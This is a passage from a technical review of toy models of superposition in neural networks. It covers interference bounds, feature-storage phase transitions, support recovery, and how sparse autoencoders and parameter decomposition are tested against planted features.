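L_on = average of (u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²

Here u is the value of the active feature, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. L_off measures false signals when a feature is absent, and L_on measures errors in the output when it is active. Because features are usually absent, L_off has far more weight. A more negative bias reduces L_off but makes the outputs for active features less accurate.

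The table shows this trade-off for p = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and a = 1. The figures are hand calculations from the formulas.

| Bias | Error when the feature is absent | Error when it is active | Loss per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.009 | 0.0050 |
| −0.1 | 0.00075 | 0.017 | 0.0009 |
| −0.2 | 0.00006 | 0.041 | 0.0005 |
| −0.3 | 0.000002 | 0.076 | 0.0008 |

A network that stores nothing has a loss of 0.0033 per feature at this density, so without a bias, storing everything is worse than storing nothing. If a can vary as well as b, the best setting is about a = 1.35 and b = −0.30, which lowers the loss to 0.00031. The network then outputs zero for feature values below about 0.22 unless interference pushes them up.

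The bias has to match the combined interference of all the active features. When only one feature is active at a time, the best bias is about the size of a single overlap, according to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). With 2,048 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.02. At p = 0.01 and n = 8,192, about 82 features are active at once, and the bias has to be about fifteen times larger than that.

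### The least possible interference

Training can choose a and b freely, but the number of dimensions limits σ. The argument takes a few steps:

1. Rescale G so that every diagonal entry is 1. The diagonal then adds up to n.
2. The diagonal sum also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches its special directions. G has rank at most m, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero.
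3. The squares of all entries add up to at least the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues share the total equally, at n/m each, which gives n²/m.
4. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n²/m − n for the interference, or n/m − 1 for each output on average.

Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, so

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The value of σ = 0.1 in the table is the minimum for p = 0.01 and four features per dimension.

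This is closely related to the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch derived in 1974 for sets of signals. For n vectors of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The same expression without the square root is the smallest possible average squared overlap. For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which the triangle reaches. When n is much larger than m, the bound approaches 1/√m.

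*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a similar proof for separate encoders and decoders and explains why the rescaling in step 1 is necessary. Shrinking all of a decoder's outputs can make its overlaps arbitrarily small. In the paper's example, a triangle's decoder returns the three features at 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of their true size, and no overlap exceeds 1/20. Dividing each output by its own scale restores the overlap of 0.5.

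Interference is lowest when G is symmetric and all its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Such a G can be written as WᵀW, so the 2022 model, which uses one shared matrix, can reach the same minimum σ as a model with separate matrices.

Getting close to the minimum is also easy. Borobia and colleagues generated seven sets of random directions with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension and gave each set its best linear decoder. The average squared overlap was at most 0.05% above the minimum. They show that any excess measures how unevenly the features share the dimensions. Since random directions come this close, finding that a trained network is near the minimum, or that its dimensionalities add up to nearly m, is weak evidence of a special arrangement.

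The choice of decoder matters. If random directions are decoded with their own transpose, as in the 2022 model, the variance of their interference at four features per dimension is about a third above the minimum. Training has to spread the directions more evenly to remove that excess.

### Weights built by hand

If only a, b and σ matter, then any weights with the right three values should perform as well as trained ones. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by constructing such weights from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. They chose m of its n columns at random and calculated

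G_ij = (1/m) Σ_k H_ik H_jk

where k runs over the chosen columns. Every diagonal entry is an average of m ones and therefore equals 1. G is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all n/m, so σ has its minimum value. The printed definition of H in the paper combines the binary digits of i and j with "exclusive or", which would make all the rows equal up to their sign. The standard definition uses "and" and gives the perpendicular rows that the argument needs.

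A plot of the matrix for n = 256 and m = 40 shows nested, repeating patterns like those of a Persian rug, which gave the paper its name. Trained weights have no such patterns. Cowsik and colleagues chose a and b numerically and plotted the loss against m/n. The constructed and trained networks had essentially the same loss curves, and both did much better than a linear network over most of the range.

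The strongest evidence for the three-number description is that two networks with very different weights have the same loss. This match also makes it less likely that the trained networks stopped too early, which their stopping rule could allow when the loss is noisy. It does not rule out another arrangement with a lower loss.

The three numbers don't fully describe a very small rug. With n = 4 and m = 2, one choice of two columns gives two antipodal pairs, while another with the same σ gives two pairs of features with identical directions, so no decoder can tell the features in a pair apart. When there are few features, it matters whether interference is positive or negative and when it occurs. With thousands, positive and negative terms mix in every output, and the choice of columns hardly matters.

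### How the loss falls as features become rarer

If m/n is much smaller than p, interference overwhelms the signal and the loss stays close to p/3 per feature, about the same as storing nothing. If m/n is much larger than p, the loss is roughly

L ≈ constant × p²n/m

apart from a logarithmic factor. The interference variance σ² is proportional to pn/m, and the resulting error on the active features occurs with probability p. Making features half as common therefore reduces the loss about fourfold, whereas it only halves the loss of a network that drops them. Doubling m halves the loss.

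The logarithm comes from the bias. To keep the outputs of thousands of absent features near zero, Cowsik and colleagues use the bias to set a threshold of about σ√(2 ln(1/p)), which makes L_off smaller than pσ². This threshold also distorts active features, adding an error of order σ² ln(1/p), so the upper limit on the loss is proportional to (p²n/m) ln(1/p).

*Emergent phases of superposition* gives the constant. For values between 0 and 1, its formula becomes

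L ≈ (1/6)(p²n/m) ln(1/p)

At p = 0.01 and n = 4m, the formula gives a loss of 0.00031, the same as the best setting found above. The match is this close partly by luck at this density, because the formula holds only in the limit where many features are active but they are still a tiny fraction of all features. A linear network has a loss of about 0.0025 in the same setting, eight times as high.

### Whether another decoder would do better

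Cowsik and colleagues claim that the ReLU is close to the best choice. They say that replacing it with any other function that acts on each output separately, or adding a step that filters out some outputs, can improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

The proof considers a decoder that is given the exact set of active features but must still estimate the value u from u + ν. Even the best estimate has an error of at least a constant times σ² when σ is below 1/4, so the loss is at least a constant times p²n/m. Most of the remaining error is in estimating how strongly features are active, which identifying the active features doesn't remove.

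However, this lower limit and the upper limit for the ReLU differ by a factor of ln(1/p), which grows without bound as features become rarer, so the proof doesn't establish a constant factor. The ReLU does have a higher loss than a function with a jump, which returns its input unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. The jump function avoids most of the distortion because it doesn't subtract a bias from large values. In the Gaussian description with p = 0.01 and n = 4m, a threshold of 0.35 lowers the loss only from 0.00031 to about 0.00028. At p = one in a million, with the same n/m and enough features for the Gaussian to apply, the loss would be more than five times lower than with the ReLU. The ReLU is close to optimal at moderate densities and falls behind slowly as p shrinks.

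Cowsik and colleagues apply their argument to sparse autoencoders. They expect that none of the proposed replacements for the ReLU, such as keeping only the k largest outputs, will remove the noise in the recovered values. The argument does not cover the decoders used in compressed sensing, which Shi and colleagues put in a separate class. These decoders infer all the active features together from the whole hidden vector, so interference no longer acts as noise.

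Noisy values are also a problem for networks that compute with stored features, because errors can build up from step to step. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that such networks do only simple computations, correct errors along the way, use several layers to isolate features, or never isolate them. They did not test these possibilities.

### Why the polygons disappear

Antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons all reach the minimum σ for the features they store, as the rug does, but they distribute the interference differently. A feature in a small group usually receives no interference and occasionally receives a lot, whereas a feature in a large network receives a little from many others at once.

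Small groups without positive overlaps, such as the antipodal pairs that Elhage and colleagues found, hold at most two features per dimension. Storing more than two causes errors even when a single feature is active. The table compares three ways to handle four features per dimension at p = 0.01, using the loss formulas from earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Loss per feature |
|---|---|
| Half the features in antipodal pairs, half dropped | 0.0017 |
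| All features in octagons, eight to a plane | about 0.0012 |
| All features spread over thousands of dimensions | 0.00031 |

Neighbouring corners of an octagon overlap by 71% of their squared length, so a strongly active feature always disturbs its neighbours, and the loss falls only in proportion to p. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps are so small that one active feature doesn't disturb the others, and the loss falls almost in proportion to p². This arrangement needs large m as well as large n, since two dimensions can't hold more than two nearly perpendicular directions.

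With exactly two features per dimension, the comparison reverses. At p = 0.01, antipodal pairs have a loss of p²/6, or 0.000017 per feature, compared with about 0.00009 for the Gaussian arrangement with the same σ. Pairs are better because they cause errors only when both members are active. A single pair would keep the largest ratio in the check above at 1, but Cowsik and colleagues found that this ratio approached zero in large networks. Training appears to have missed the better arrangement in those networks, much as the small networks of Chen and colleagues stopped at a pentagon. The conclusion that large trained networks are optimal should therefore be limited to arrangements in which interference is Gaussian.

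Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the analysis heuristic because it takes the equal diagonal entries and biases from experiments without proving that they must occur. Their own proof for features that are either 0 or 1 uses similar ingredients. If the unit-length directions are spread evenly and add up to zero, every output has the same bias, −1/2 + p. This puts the threshold about halfway between an absent feature and an active one.

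The Gaussian is also an approximation at any finite size. *Emergent phases of superposition* reports that it overestimates the large values of interference that get past the bias, so it predicts a slightly higher loss than trained networks reach. The paper also found that the assumption of equal treatment fails in narrow networks, which keep some uniform features and drop others.

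## 2025 and 2026: how width decides how many features are kept

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 MIT study, examines how fast the toy model's loss falls as the hidden layer gets wider. Its largest networks had 10,240 features, all with the same importance and with active values spread evenly between 0 and 2. The features differed only in how often they occurred. Feature i is active with probability p_i, with features numbered from most to least frequent. The p_i add up to E, the average number of active features per input, which was 1 in most runs.

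The researchers also controlled how many features the network stored. One optimiser setting applied ordinary weight decay, which produced what they call weak superposition. Another pulled the length of every feature direction towards one, which produced strong superposition. Because the training method imposed both regimes, the experiment shows the effects of each but not which one a network would reach by itself.

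### Dropping rare features or letting all features overlap

Under weight decay, the networks stored only about as many features as they had dimensions, or a few times as many, and mostly the frequent ones. Nearly all the loss came from the dropped features. Each adds 4p_i/3, because the average squared value of an active feature is 4/3. The measured losses were slightly higher than predicted because the networks did not keep exactly the most frequent features.

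How fast this loss falls depends on the frequencies. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, and the network keeps the m most frequent features, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss did not follow a power law.

When the optimiser pushed the lengths of all the feature vectors towards one, the networks stored every feature, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for all three frequency distributions. This follows from the Welch bound, because the squared error from interference is proportional to the average squared overlap between feature vectors, which is at least about 1/m. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

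The 1/m rule fails when a few features are far more frequent than the rest. The fitted exponent was about 1 up to α = 1.5 and about 2(α − 1) beyond that. The researchers explain the second value by counting directions. At most about m²/2 directions can all have overlaps as small as 1/√m, so the rarer features get larger overlaps, and their combined frequency falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). This explanation is weak because any part of the loss that still fell as 1/m would dominate in wide networks and bring the exponent back to 1. The 2(α − 1) rule therefore requires training to suppress the 1/m part, which the researchers suggest but do not derive. They describe the rule as an observation.

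### Identical features in two groups

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which shares two researchers with the 2025 study, removed the weight decay so that training determined how many features were stored. The main experiment had 10,000 features with the same importance and density, p = 0.005, so an average of E = 50 were active. Each feature's direction started as a random vector of length one, so every network initially stored all the features.

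In narrow networks, the features split into two groups. Directions in one group had lengths of order one, and those in the other had shrunk almost to zero. The biases split in the same way. Since the features are identical, only the random starting weights and the random training inputs can have determined which ones the network kept. Above a certain width, all the directions had nearly the same length and the network stored every feature.

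This result is more convincing because the narrow networks had to remove features that they stored at the start. Longer training also did not change the results, whereas too little training had created apparent superposition in Bal's control networks.

To count the stored features, the researchers used the participation ratio:

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

If four of ten directions have length one and the rest have length zero, r = 4²/4 = 4. A fifth direction of length 0.5 raises r to about 4.4. Unlike the sum of squared lengths that Elhage and colleagues used, r does not change if all the weights are multiplied by a constant. But r can still be misleading because it compares only lengths. If the features are always active, their directions can all be equally short, which makes r equal to n even though the network stores no feature separately.

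In the experiment, r was always greater than m, so even the narrow networks used superposition. Networks stored the most features per dimension near the width at which they began to store every feature. This critical width, m*, is defined as the smallest width at which the lengths form a single cluster.

They call the change a continuous phase transition because the stored fraction r/n rises smoothly to 1 and then stays there. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, by contrast, the best weights could jump from one arrangement to another. The continuous transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of many active features, many dimensions and far more features than either.

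### Comparing the cost of a stored and a dropped feature

To predict r, the researchers simplified the trained network. They assumed that r features have equal biases and directions of equal length, while the other n − r features have no direction. They treated the interference in each output as Gaussian noise with the smallest variance that the Welch bound allows, and then chose the r with the lowest total loss.

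If a dropped feature's bias supplies its average value, the feature adds 4p/3 − p² to the loss, or 0.0066 at p = 0.005. In the trained networks, the biases of dropped features usually settled at negative values, where their gradient is zero, so the outputs stayed at zero and each dropped feature added 0.0067.

If the network stores every feature, the limiting formula for the loss per feature from the previous section becomes, for active values between 0 and 2,

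L ≈ (2/3) × (E²/(nm)) × ln(n/E)

With m = 1,000, this gives (2/3) × 0.00025 × 5.30 ≈ 0.0009. Minimizing the Gaussian loss numerically, without taking the limit, gives about 0.0011. Either way, storing a feature adds much less loss than dropping it.

The comparison is less simple in a narrow network, because stored features interfere with each other. Suppose that the network stores a fraction f of the features. Only those features cause interference, so the loss of each stored feature is about f times what it would be if the network stored all of them. With A for the loss per feature when all are stored and B for the loss of a dropped feature, the average loss is

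f²A + (1 − f)B

The loss is lowest at f = B/(2A). If A = B, storing all the features gives the same loss as storing none, and storing half of them gives a loss 25% lower. Storing only some of the features can therefore be best even when they are all identical.

Storing everything is best only when A is at most B/2. At the critical width, the last feature's own loss is half the cost of dropping it, and the extra interference it causes in all the other features accounts for the other half. Setting A = B/2 gives

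m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265. A equals B at a width of half that, about 132.

The formula for A assumes that interference is small, but it is not small in narrow networks. The table therefore shows hand calculations from the Gaussian loss itself, again for n = 10,000 and E = 50. These calculations ignore variation in the number of active features between inputs.

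| Width m | Loss per feature if all are stored | Lowest loss per feature | Features stored at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0057 | about 3,000 |
| 200 | 0.0051 | 0.0048 | about 6,000 |
| 350 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | all |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | all |

In this numerical calculation, storing every feature becomes the best choice at a width of about 330, whereas the formula gives 265. The researchers treat the trained networks as fully representing their features from a width of 350, which is closer to the numerical value.

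They also trained two restricted versions of the model to test the simplification. In one, all the directions had to have the same length but could point anywhere. Above the critical width, its loss, length and biases were very close to those of the unrestricted model, and the variance of its overlaps reached the theoretical minimum. In the other, the directions were fixed at random, and training could adjust only a common length and a common bias. The loss curve still had the same general shape. These results support the description of stored features, but they do not test the transition because neither version can drop features.

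### What moves the critical width

The critical width grows almost in proportion to the number of active features. With 10,000 features, the formula gives 69 dimensions for E = 10, 265 for E = 50 and 461 for E = 100. Trained networks followed this pattern across a wide range of densities.

The same expression appears in compressed sensing, where it gives the number of measurements needed to recover the whole vector. Here, m* is instead the width at which dropping features no longer lowers the average squared error.

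The factor in front of E ln(n/E) is less reliable than the formula's dependence on E. In the limiting calculation, the critical width m* shrinks as the active values become more alike and reaches zero if every active feature has the value 1, but in the trained networks it grew. Solving the Gaussian approximation numerically gives the observed trend.

In line with the 2024 analysis, the loss is proportional to E far below the critical width and grows almost as E² above it. The 2025 study found that the loss was roughly proportional to E even when the network stored every feature, but its networks had only a few active features per input. This small number probably explains the result, because the bias then has to remove little more than a single overlap and distorts the active features less.

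Features that tend to be active together also raise the critical width. The researchers kept the average number of active features at E = 20 but made the number vary more from input to input, without favouring any particular group of features. Networks then had to be wider before storing every feature became worthwhile. The added variation also raised the loss of networks that already stored every feature, but had little effect on those that dropped many. The researchers expect a different pattern at the extreme, because if all the features are always active together with the same value, a single dimension is enough to recover every input.

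### Whether a large network treats equal features equally

*The Persian Rug* described large networks as treating all uniform features alike, but this is not true below the critical width. The two accounts agree on the loss when the network is either very narrow or wide enough. In a very narrow network, the loss is nearly the same as storing nothing, whether the network stores every feature badly or drops most of them. In a wide network, both accounts give a loss that falls as 1/m.

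Between these extremes, at a width of 100, the loss in the table is about 10% lower for a split network than for one that stores every feature. The solution that treats every feature alike is therefore the best only among equal arrangements, and in narrow networks an unequal one has lower loss.

The two sets of experiments are harder to reconcile. The 2024 paper attributed the uneven diagonal entries of G in its smaller networks to the networks' size. Dropped features would instead leave many entries near zero. Adding features should not prevent this, because the critical ratio m*/n is about p ln(1/p) for a fixed p and does not depend on n. At p = 0.005 it is 0.026, or about 0.033 by the numerical calculation. Perhaps few of the 2024 networks had such a low ratio of dimensions to features. They also had separate encoding and decoding matrices and a different stopping rule, which may have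 led to different solutions. Neither paper tests these explanations.

### Features with unequal frequencies

The 2026 researchers then let feature frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^(−ε). At ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most frequent feature is about five times as common as the average, and the least frequent is about 80% as common as the average.

Narrow networks now mostly kept the frequent features and added rarer ones as the width increased. The rarest features are the least worth storing, so they need a wider network, and the critical width rose with ε.

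The loss fell as the frequencies became more unequal, even when the average number of active features stayed the same. The Gaussian approximation did not predict this because, in the limit, it depends only on the average frequency. It treats every stored feature alike, but in the trained networks, frequent features took up a larger share of the hidden space. Those features received less interference, so they needed a less negative bias and a shorter direction vector.

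To account for this effect, the researchers calculated how the best share, length and bias change when one feature becomes slightly more common than the others. The calculation predicted the direction of all three changes correctly but overestimated their size. It is valid only for small differences in frequency, and a feature five times as common as the average is well outside that range.

The transition is clear only for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths varied continuously from the most to the least frequent feature even in narrow networks, so there were no separate groups of stored and dropped features. The critical width is therefore of limited use for predictions about features whose frequencies differ greatly.

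Some networks in the 2025 study had 1,000 features, with one active on average. If all features are equally frequent, the formula gives a critical width of about 7, and even the narrowest of these networks had 10 dimensions. The formula is unreliable with so few active features, but it suggests that networks in the weak regime with fairly equal frequencies dropped features because of weight decay, not because they were too narrow.

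### Recovering the set of active features

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses support recovery as an alternative to squared error, requiring the output to be nonzero for exactly the active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict the features to the values 0 and 1, since a feature with a tiny value would be impossible to distinguish from an absent one.

One of their results covers every possible set of up to k active features. Suppose that feature i is absent and k others are active. In the worst case, they are the k features with the largest positive overlaps with W_i, and the bias has to cancel their sum. If feature i is active along with k − 1 others, the worst case is the k − 1 most negative overlaps, and the output still has to be positive. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature,

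(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, without their signs) < ‖W_i‖²

An antipodal pair has one overlap of −1, so it meets the condition for one active feature but not for two. In a triangle, the overlaps are −0.5. Two active features give a sum of 0.5, which is below 1, so the network can identify any two of the three. A pentagon fails for two active features because 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 is more than 1.

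Ivanitskiy and colleagues solved the condition exactly for equiangular tight frames. When n > m + 1, the largest possible k is ⌊⌈√(m(n−1)/(n−m))⌉/2⌋. The halving follows from a new result that, with at most one exception, each direction in such a frame has a reasonably balanced number of positive and negative overlaps. The worst case can then include both positive overlaps, which cause false signals, and negative overlaps, which hide a true signal. A triangle avoids the halving because all of its overlaps are negative.

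For 50 features in 25 dimensions, all the overlaps are 1/7 or −1/7 and the formula gives k = 3. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show an example where such a network identifies a particular set of six active features. The guarantee is lower because it must hold for every set of the guaranteed size. For random Gaussian directions, they prove a slightly weaker guarantee, on the order of √(m/log n) active features.

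When features are active at random, the limit is much higher, on the order of m/log n, because unfavourable sets are unlikely. With the threshold halfway between an absent and an active feature, an output is wrong only if its interference exceeds half the signal. The interference is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is very unlikely to be that large for any one output. The logarithm comes from requiring all n outputs to be correct at once. A version of the theorem also guarantees that every output, after doubling, is within a chosen distance of its true value, but halving that distance cuts the number of active features allowed to about a quarter.

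The guarantees are very conservative at practical sizes. With 10,000 features, covering 50 active ones with 90% probability takes about 5,700 dimensions under the random theorem, even if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound allows. Covering every possible set of 50 takes about 5,000, if a suitable frame exists. The trained networks stored all their features with 350 or more dimensions, so the theorems are more useful for showing how capacity grows than for estimating how wide a network must be.

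Part of the gap comes from the different measures of recovery. By the Gaussian calculation, the bias that minimizes squared error at m = 1,000 is about 2.5 times the typical interference. With this bias, the network still gives small false outputs for about 0.6% of absent features, or roughly 60 per input, and outputs zero for many weakly active features. Such a network has a low squared error but would fail support recovery on almost every input.

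## The model as a test with known answers, and what carries over to trained networks

Squared error and support recovery both compare a network's output with the true feature values, which researchers know only because they generated the data. That knowledge also makes the toy model a useful test for interpretability methods, because researchers can run a method on a small ReLU output model and compare the features it finds with the columns of W.

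Trained networks have no known answers to check a method against, so researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how accurately the method's features reconstruct the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders got broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't show that the method has found something the network learned.

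### Recovering planted features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder expands a hidden vector h into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and rebuilds h as a sum of directions, each scaled by its latent. In the simplest version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values and keeps most of them at zero. If the method works, each latent corresponds to one feature i, and the latent's direction matches W_i.

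Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they constructed artificial activations from known features and trained autoencoders on them. Their early 2023 slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, summarize the design. They trained many autoencoders with different penalties and numbers of latents. For each true feature, they took the highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averaged these values over all features. The autoencoders recovered the planted features, contrary to some initial expectations for such a simple method.

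The average similarity needs a baseline, because an autoencoder with many latents can match a feature by chance. By a hand calculation, 20 random directions in a plane give an average of about 0.98, and 200 random directions in ten dimensions give about 0.75. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence in two dimensions and much stronger evidence in ten.

The interim report also found substantial differences between the toy data and a language model. When the researchers repeated the comparison in early 2023 with a very small language model, the results for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike.

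### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong features

In 2026, Bal used a trained ReLU output model for a stricter test of autoencoders. The model had n = 32, m = 8, p = 0.05 and importances of 0.9^i. It stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's hidden vectors. Some used the L1 penalty, and others, called TopK autoencoders, kept only the k largest latents for each input. A stored feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some learned direction was at least 0.90.

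| Autoencoder | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest L1 penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| Strongest L1 penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The TopK autoencoder with k = 13 had the lowest reconstruction error, 34 times lower than with k = 4, but recovered the fewest features. Someone who did not know the true features and chose by reconstruction error would have picked it. An average input has only 1.1 active stored features, so an autoencoder with 13 active latents can reconstruct it by combining directions that match no feature.

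*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes the same argument about the number of active latents and uses toy data to look for a remedy. In one test with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the overlap between the autoencoder's own directions was roughly lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. The toy data thus helped validate a check that researchers can run on any autoencoder without knowing the true features.

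Bal then gave the model inputs with one active feature and checked whether the matching latent became active. For the autoencoder with k = 4, two of the 22 latents never did, although their directions had cosine similarities above 0.999 with the matching features.

Antipodal pairs explain both failures. When two features point in opposite directions, the autoencoder learns one direction for both. Because its latents cannot be negative, the latent for that direction responds to one feature in the pair and never to the other, so an auditor using it to monitor the second feature would always miss it. A score that ignores the sign of the cosine similarity counts both features as recovered. The direction is still useful for changing the model's output. When Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, the output of the feature it had never responded to rose about 310 times as much as the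 other outputs changed on average.

Bal's abstract says that up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery test in a poor autoencoder had latents that never responded. This is misleading because the figure refers to 17 of all 22 stored features, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a later run with k = 13, three of the 18 features that passed had latents that never responded. Only two or three features had passed in the earlier runs, so the rates for this autoencoder are unreliable.

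Bal also tried the method on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. He had to estimate the direction of each of 83 concepts from example prompts and lower the required similarity to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of them had a latent that never responded. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### Recovering the columns of W from the weights

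Sparse autoencoders decompose activations, while *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes the weights into parts that the network uses on different inputs. The toy model has a clear correct answer for this method. Column i of W multiplies x_i, so the network needs it only when feature i is active. A correct decomposition therefore has one part for each feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere.

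The method writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices, each a column vector times a row vector. A small network predicts how necessary each part is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between its prediction and 1, so a part with a prediction of 1 stays unchanged and a part with a prediction of 0 can be partly or completely removed. The loss penalizes any difference between the sum of the parts and W, and between the outputs of the altered network and the original. It also pushes the predictions towards zero, so the method uses as few parts as possible for each input.

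In models with five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten, the columns of W and the method's best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of 1.000. The parts were 0.993 and 1.010 times as long as the columns, respectively, compared with about 0.9 for an earlier method. The five-feature run allowed 20 parts, and 15 shrank to almost nothing. This is better evidence than the similarity score, because 20 random directions in a plane would score nearly as high.

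A harder version adds an identity matrix between encoding and decoding, which leaves the hidden vector unchanged. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods often split features into finer and finer ones as researchers add latents, even when a layer performs a single linear operation. For five features in two dimensions, the correct decomposition has seven parts, five for W and two for the identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues found all seven, while the earlier method failed.

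### What passing the test establishes

A method that cannot recover known features from a few dozen numbers is unlikely to be reliable on a language model. Success on the toy model is weaker evidence that a method will work on a language model, because the toy data fit the methods' assumptions unusually well. For example, sparse autoencoders assume that a hidden vector is a sum of a few directions, which is true by construction in the toy model.

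Researchers can also use the known answer to choose settings. In another model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, their method assigned several parts to the same feature when the penalty on the predictions was weak, and its decomposition was inaccurate when the penalty was strong. They could see which setting gave the right parts. They expect their method to be less sensitive to such choices than its predecessor, but they had not yet applied it to a language model.

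The correct answer is also less obvious when a network computes something. In one such model, 50 neurons approximate 100 ReLU functions, and the researchers were initially unsure how to divide its output matrix. The earlier method had split the matrix into about 100 parts, while the new one treated it as a single part. The researchers prefer the new answer because it reproduces the network's calculations more cleanly, but they had not built that answer into the model.

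Theory gives another reason for caution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses similar data and says that an autoencoder fully recovers the features only if its latents equal the true values, so matching directions alone is not enough. The latents may be in a different order, and there may be extra ones that stay at zero. Shi and colleagues report that, in the cases theorists have solved exactly, the best autoencoders recover the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions.

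### What the 2022 researchers expected to generalize

Elhage and colleagues thought that real networks were likely to have superposition and a mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and that the link to adversarial examples might carry over too. They were much less certain about the geometry of the features and the jumps during training.

"Toy Models of Superposition" mainly argues that its toy models agree with observations of larger networks. Many layers of these networks contain both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer. Neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because these layers have to distinguish many rare cases, such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch.

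These observations support the model only modestly, because researchers had already made them and there are other explanations. For example, Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and co-workers in which neurons became polysemantic by chance, even though the networks had enough neurons to give each feature its own. A more convincing test would measure how rare the features in a layer are and predict how many share dimensions, but that requires a list of the features, which researchers don't have.

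### Objections to the assumptions

The most basic objection to the toy model is that the researchers built the features into its inputs. The model shows that a network can use superposition when its inputs consist of many rare features, but not that a language model's inputs have this structure. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is very unclear which results generalize. They suggest training a larger network without superposition, even if it performs badly, and using its neurons as a list of true features for studying ordinary networks.

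The planted features are also independent in most of the experiments. The 2022 paper includes runs with correlated features, in which the features were arranged quite differently, and *Sparse but Wrong* adds positive and negative correlations to its toy data. The correct answer is still known when features are correlated, but results that depend on independence, such as the exact phase boundaries, no longer hold.

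The toy model also simplifies features by treating each one as a single number with a single direction. The angle of an edge in a photograph, for example, has no natural beginning or end, so a circle might represent it better than a line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests such cases with 48 shapes, made up of six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and helices. Each shape occupies its own randomly placed subspace, and each artificial activation is a sum of points on a few of the shapes, plus noise. TopK autoencoders captured these subspaces best at an intermediate number of active latents. Even when they did not capture a shape, the researchers could sometimes reconstruct it from the latents. Known-answer tests can therefore include more complicated features, but this one does not show how a trained network would arrange them, because the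 researchers chose the subspaces.

The absolute-value experiment partly answers the objection that the network only copies its input, because networks in that experiment computed with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues ask, however, whether the absolute-value function is representative. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that suggests computation needs much more space than storage. If a fixed number of features are active, storing which of d features they are takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d. Computing d outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of inputs is active, takes at least on the order of √(d log d) neurons in a network of fixed depth and limited numerical precision, if the network design must work for any list of pairs. For a million outputs, these expressions give about 14 and 3,700, ignoring constant factors. A network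 built for one specific list may need fewer neurons. Even so, the widths at which the toy model stores all its features are a poor guide to how many features a layer can compute.

Squared error and uniformly distributed values are also choices. Changing the values to 0 and 1 moves the boundary between features sharing dimensions and being dropped, but does not remove it. Changing the training goal matters more. If the network has to identify exactly which features are active, superposition is still possible, but the proven guarantees require much wider networks. Neither goal matches that of language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An error on a feature affects their training loss only if it changes the prediction.

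### Loss and width in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* makes the most direct numerical comparison with language models. The loss of its toy networks fell roughly as 1/m when they stored every feature. The paper then examines four families of openly available language models.

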